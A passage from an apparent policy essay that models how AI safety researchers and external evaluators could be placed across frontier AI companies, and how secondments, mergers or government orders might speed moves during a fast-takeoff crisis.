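Nobody can assign researchers to companies, and few of those who left OpenAI for safety reasons would accept a job at a developer they trusted even less. A funder could still help spread researchers out by supporting those who take safety jobs at less popular companies. Spreading them out also has a drawback not included in the numbers, since each company can use its safety staff to look more responsible than it is.

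### Working from outside

Some researchers think no frontier developer deserves their help. Coxon, who rejected both OpenAI and Anthropic, has argued that the world may eventually need a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. Fortune (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hardly any safety researcher could reach that many people from inside a company, though even an audience that size may do little if governments don't act.

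Staying outside only to remain mobile is a weaker plan. An outsider has no unvested shares in a developer, no rival's secrets and often no long notice period, so she might need two months to move instead of four. But she has to join a developer whichever company leads. With s still at 0.5, the model's result for her is about 0.46 with 24 months left, 0.33 with six and 0.17 with three, lower than the California researcher's in every case. The case for staying outside therefore depends on the work itself, such as campaigning, writing rules or testing models for the public.

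Embedded evaluators avoid much of the problem, because one organization can place people at several developers before anyone knows which will lead. If evaluators had half an insider's influence at every company, they would score 0.50 on the same scale however little time was left. That is more than someone joining a single company would score with three months left, but less than they would score with 24. With a quarter of an insider's influence, evaluators would score 0.25, less than someone joining a single company would in any of the three cases. The terms of access therefore matter a great deal, and Anthropic has given METR access much closer to an employee's than OpenAI has given its assessors. Some developers may not let evaluators in at all.

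Shared research doesn't need anyone to move, and it can reach every company at once. But the leading company still has to read it, believe it and spend time on it during the busiest months in its history. Zarkesh similarly argues that under any agreement on pace, outside evaluators will face judgement calls, so each company will have to trust the others to keep to the spirit of the deal.

Employees can also act together without changing jobs. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 people at frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. If the companies agreed to slow down, researchers would have more time to change jobs and less need to do so.

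Placing evaluators early and having safety teams at several companies look like the best protection against a fast takeoff, because neither requires researchers to move at the last minute. Someone choosing a job today should give more weight to the role, and whether it carries real authority, than to which company is slightly ahead.

### What could change in a crisis

These durations all come from ordinary years. In a crisis, the leading company might stop hiring because it feared spies or had no time to train anyone. In the model, s would then fall to zero for everyone outside that company, and the value of joining one company would drop to 0.40 however much time was left. A company worried about spies would probably stop hiring from rivals first.

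Secondments could shorten a move. A researcher on secondment works temporarily at another company but remains employed by her own, so her shares may keep vesting, depending on the terms. Her employer has consented, so it has no reason to enforce a non-compete. If she could start within a week, the model's value with three months left would rise from 0.40 to about 0.68, which is higher than its value for an ordinary researcher with two years left. The two companies would first have to agree on what she may reveal, what she may see and whether she may take anything back to her employer.

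A merger would remove the barrier between two safety teams, but it would take longer to arrange, and regulators might object. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's board, after firing Sam Altman, had approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about replacing him and possibly merging the two companies, and that Amodei declined. Leaders can therefore consider a merger within days, but a crisis at one company may give the other little reason to accept.

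A government could order companies to share safety staff, or combine their work in one project and decide who joins. It could set aside contract terms and competition law more easily than the companies could. It could also make moves harder. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, for example, cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from two models at once. An order would get an American researcher into the building quickly, but her new colleagues might see her as the government's inspector and tell her less.

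Secondments look like the most practical of these, and companies could prepare for them now by agreeing on standard terms, vetting a few volunteers and exchanging staff for short projects. They should do this before one of them is clearly ahead, because each company has a reason to agree to the terms while it thinks it might fall behind, but a company with a secure lead has much less to gain from letting in its rivals' researchers.
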